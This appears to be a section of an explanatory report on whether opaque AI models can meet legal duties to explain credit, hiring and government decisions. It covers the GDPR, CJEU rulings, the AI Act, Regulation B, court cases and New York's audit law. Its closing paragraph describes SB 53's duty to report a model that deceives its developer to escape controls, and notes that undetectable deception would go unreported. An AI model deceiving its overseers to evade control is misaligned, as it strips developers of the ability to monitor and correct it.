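The main loss would be the chance to discover a bad reason that nobody was looking for. Suppose a network lowers the score of people who apply for a loan at three in the morning, and so penalises night-shift nurses. A proof would show that the bank treated every applicant by the same rule. Inspectors would find the problem only if they thought to vary the time of the application, and applicants would hear about it only if the bank included the time in its counterfactual explanations. If the model were readable, anyone could see that it used the time of day.

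For loans, where readable models often perform well, this is a strong reason to require them. But nobody yet knows how to build a readable model that can match a large language model. If a large language model screens loan applications, the problem affecting the nurses will be found only if an inspector thinks to test whether the time of day matters.

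## What does the law require, and can an opaque model meet it?

Lenders in the European Union and the United States already have to explain many credit refusals, and neither legal system excuses a lender because its model is too complex to understand. But courts and lawmakers usually accept much less than a faithful explanation of the model's internal workings. Most failures to explain decisions so far have had causes other than model complexity, such as companies keeping their methods secret and officials not enforcing the rules.

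### Does the GDPR grant a right to explanation?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, adopted in 2016, restricts decisions that are made entirely by computer and seriously affect someone, such as the refusal of an online loan application. If a company may make such a decision because a contract requires it or the person agreed, the person can still state their view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only the preamble mentions a right to an explanation of the decision itself, and the preamble helps judges interpret the law but doesn't create rights on its own.

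In 2016, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the regulation would create a right to explanation, and that this would challenge machine learning. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi soon objected that no such right existed. They pointed out that lawmakers had considered putting explanation into the binding text but had left it in the preamble. They took Article 15 to require only a general description of how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in 2017 that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

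The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had to decide who owes people this information. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had told a loan applicant their score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that banks make the decisions and it only supplies scores. But a bank usually can't explain a score it didn't calculate, so the applicant might not have got an explanation from either of them. In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that the agency itself makes an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on its score. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out that the ruling left open how much the agency must reveal.

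### A phone contract for €10 a month

The CJEU answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian phone company had refused a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When CK asked how the agency had reached this result, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing.

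An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this information was inadequate. The agency provided nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK went to another court, which appointed an expert to work out what she needed. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let her check all this, the agency would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

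The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. It reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had, that nobody can properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed list of every step satisfies the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse a failure to explain it. The CJEU added that the Austrian court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is essentially a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed after denying that the law required any explanation.

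An agency can supply such a statement even if its model is opaque. But "principles actually applied" could also mean the rule the model learned. An agency might know that a different postcode would have raised CK's score without knowing why the model relies on postcodes. Under this stricter reading, the agency could not use such a model for these decisions.

The CJEU did not have to choose between these readings. The expert expected to find a formula and a value for each factor, which suggests the agency could have explained its model. CK's obstacles were secrecy and then weak enforcement. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the CJEU's judgment.

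The judgment also requires a company that considers the information a trade secret to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied people access when this would reveal a trade secret, and the CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a rule. The procedure resembles the qualified transparency that Pasquale proposed, except that the authority or court can also pass information on to the person affected.

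These rulings still rest on the original text of the GDPR, but the European Commission has proposed changes to Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. An early draft from the member states appeared to drop those changes, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

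### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including many that assess people's credit or screen job applicants. Under Article 13, developers must make such a system transparent enough for the organisation using it (the "deployer") to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that state, for example, how accurate the system is and which uses are risky. The instructions must cover the system's ability to explain its output only where this is "applicable", so a developer of an opaque model could probably comply by testing it well and describing its limits clearly.

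Article 86 gives people affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions in which a person has the final say. A bank can explain the system's role without understanding the model, for instance by stating that a loan officer saw the score and followed it. The main elements are harder to explain if the score was the only reason. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, calls in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) for explanations that enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

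In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act and postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems:

| Provision | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13, for uses such as credit scoring and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

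Article 86 kept its date because it is in a different chapter, as the current text in the European Commission's *Article 86* shows. It is doubtful whether anyone can use it yet, because the right covers only high-risk systems and the rules that define them are among those postponed. The amended Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. On a literal reading, a bank could keep using an old model after 2027 without ever owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. A court might still decide that the Act's list of high-risk uses is enough to make the right effective now.

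This uncertainty matters less for fully automated refusals, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already give people the same right. CK, for example, could rely on the GDPR. But an applicant whose loan officer merely looked at a score before refusing may have to wait for Article 86.

Late technical standards caused the delay, not opaque models. Under the Act, systems that meet official European technical standards are presumed to comply. The standards bodies missed their deadlines of April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By then only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers how a company manages quality.

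### Four reasons for refusing a loan

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled American applicants to the specific reasons for a credit refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to name the principal ones. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB (2022), confirmed that this duty also covers lenders that use complex algorithms. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* (2022) explains that the duty remains even if the lender cannot identify the reasons. A lender in that position would have to stop using the model for refusals. In a later circular, the CFPB (2023) added that lenders may not tick an inaccurate reason on its sample form.

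The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give applicants specific reasons, but they no longer have official guidance on how that duty applies to black boxes.

The duty to give reasons is modest. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. It lets a lender cite "length of residence" without saying whether the residence was too short or why its length matters. For scoring systems, it describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who were only just approved, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

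The two methods can disagree. The bank in the previous section gives points for income and years in the job, subtracts points for debt, and approves anyone with a total of at least 30. With invented averages for the other applicants, its refused applicant compares with them like this:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Just approved | Shortfall | All applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
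| Income | 30 | 35 | 5 | 45 | 15 |
| Debt | −24 | −15 | 9 | −18 | 6 |
| Years in job | 9 | 12 | 3 | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 15 | 32 | 17 | 42 | 27 |

Debt is the main reason under one method and income under the other. Both answers are lawful, and both are accurate because the methods compare the applicant with different people. The bank can list all the factors when there are only three, but with 200, the choice of method could determine which four the applicant hears about.

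A neural network raises a further problem because it doesn't assign separate points to each factor. The effect of income may depend on debt, age of accounts and everything else on the form. The lender can use a feature attribution method, but the theorems described earlier show that an applicant may not be able to tell from the result whether more income would help. The commentary allows any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes, but it doesn't explain how to judge similarity when those two can't be calculated for a model.

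Technical opacity therefore mainly makes the notice hard to check. A lender can always produce four plausible reasons, and the applicant cannot tell whether they are the right ones. A regulator with access to the model could change each factor in turn and see whether the stated ones matter more than the rest.

### Secret scores in court

American courts have ruled very differently on scores that governments use but cannot or will not explain. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk for reoffending. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the owner of COMPAS kept the method secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court still let judges consider COMPAS scores.

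The court ruled against Loomis. He could check the information that went into the score, which came from public records and his own answers, and the trial judge had other reasons for the sentence. But the court required reports with COMPAS scores to include written warnings to judges that, among other things, the method is secret, the scores rest on data about groups, and some studies have raised doubts about how the program treats minority defendants. A judge who reads these warnings still can't tell whether a particular score is wrong.

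A federal court in Texas was more sympathetic to Houston's teachers in 2017. Their school district scored them with a private company's software, which estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. The company treated the software as a trade secret. The district did not verify the scores, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them from the limited information available. Mistakes were also hard to correct, because changing one teacher's score could alter the scores of others.

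The judge held that the teachers could take their claim of unfair procedure to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. He did not order the company to reveal its software, since in his view the remedy for an unfair policy based on secret scores was to end the policy and let the company keep its secrets. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

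Loomis's score was one consideration among several, while in Houston a low score could be the main reason for dismissing a teacher. The Houston decision also came before any trial, so it is a weaker precedent than the final judgment against Loomis. Neither case depended on a model that experts could not understand. COMPAS is secret but probably simple enough for experts to understand, and an expert with the Houston software and data could have recalculated the scores.

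The District Court of The Hague went further in 2020, in a case about SyRI, a Dutch system that let the government combine 17 categories of data, such as tax, benefit and debt records, to identify people who might be committing fraud. The government did not publish the risk model because it feared that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. It also had no duty to inform the people the system flagged.

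The court struck down the legislation behind SyRI for violating the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had described the system as a fairly simple comparison of data, without deep learning. Secrecy prevented the judges from checking this description, so they could not tell whether SyRI was opaque in the technical sense. They found the law too difficult to verify without needing to settle that question.

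### Who checks New York's hiring tools?

New York City requires a bias audit instead of an explanation. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers may use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates in the city that they use such a tool.

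The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30/50, or 0.6. Auditors need only the tool's results, so a network that nobody understands is as easy to audit as a short list of rules. The law does not forbid an employer to keep using a tool with a low ratio.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits and 13 notices. But most of the employers who published neither may not have broken the law, because they could decide for themselves whether it covered their tools. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the tool's output replaces or outweighs an employer's other grounds for a decision. An employer who decides that a recruiter's opinion matters more than the score does not have to publish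 anything. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or exempt, which is what "null compliance" means.

The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8, and ratios below that are commonly treated as a sign of possible discrimination. The tools may be fair, or employers whose tools did badly may have concluded that the law did not apply to them and published no audit.

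Official enforcement did not make up for this. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found 17 potential violations among the same companies. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective". According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, they criticised how the agency received complaints, kept records and reviewed bias audits, and found that it rarely looked for violations on its own initiative. The agency promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations.

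Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a later state audit that found a similar weakness in the city's supervision of its own AI. The city relies on its agencies to report which tools they use. Better interpretability research would not have helped here either, because an inspector cannot examine a tool that nobody has reported.

### Rules for the most capable models

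Laws about the most capable AI models protect the public from large-scale harm, such as an attack with biological weapons developed with a model's help, but do not entitle individuals to an explanation of a model's decisions. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties cover companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. As amended, it closely follows SB 53 and is set to take effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, developers can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.

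| Rules | Safety policies | Risk assessments and tests | Serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Published | Summaries published with new models | Reported to the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| RAISE Act | Published | Summaries published with new models | Reported to the state within 72 hours |
| EU code, for models with systemic risk | Given to the EU's AI Office | Full report given to the AI Office | Reported within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

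Developers can do all of this without knowing how their models work inside. They can write a policy, run the tests it describes and report what went wrong. The EU code also covers documentation, such as the number of parameters and the sources of training data, but this describes how a developer built the model, not what the model learned. The code does name transparency into a model's written reasoning as an example of a new safety measure developers might use.

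These laws are also easy to defend. Requiring companies to explain a leading model's inner workings would currently amount to a ban, since nobody could comply. Published policies at least give outsiders a standard to hold a company to, and SB 53 lets California fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own policy. Companies may remove trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

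The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only since August 2026. The European Parliament notes that following the code does not give a company the presumption of compliance that an official standard would, and that by October the Commission had not yet requested any standards for these models. In November 2025, the Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

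Technical opacity does make one of the duties in SB 53 harder to enforce. Companies must report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. If a model deceived a company successfully, and nobody could detect this from its activations, the company would have nothing to report and would appear to have complied.
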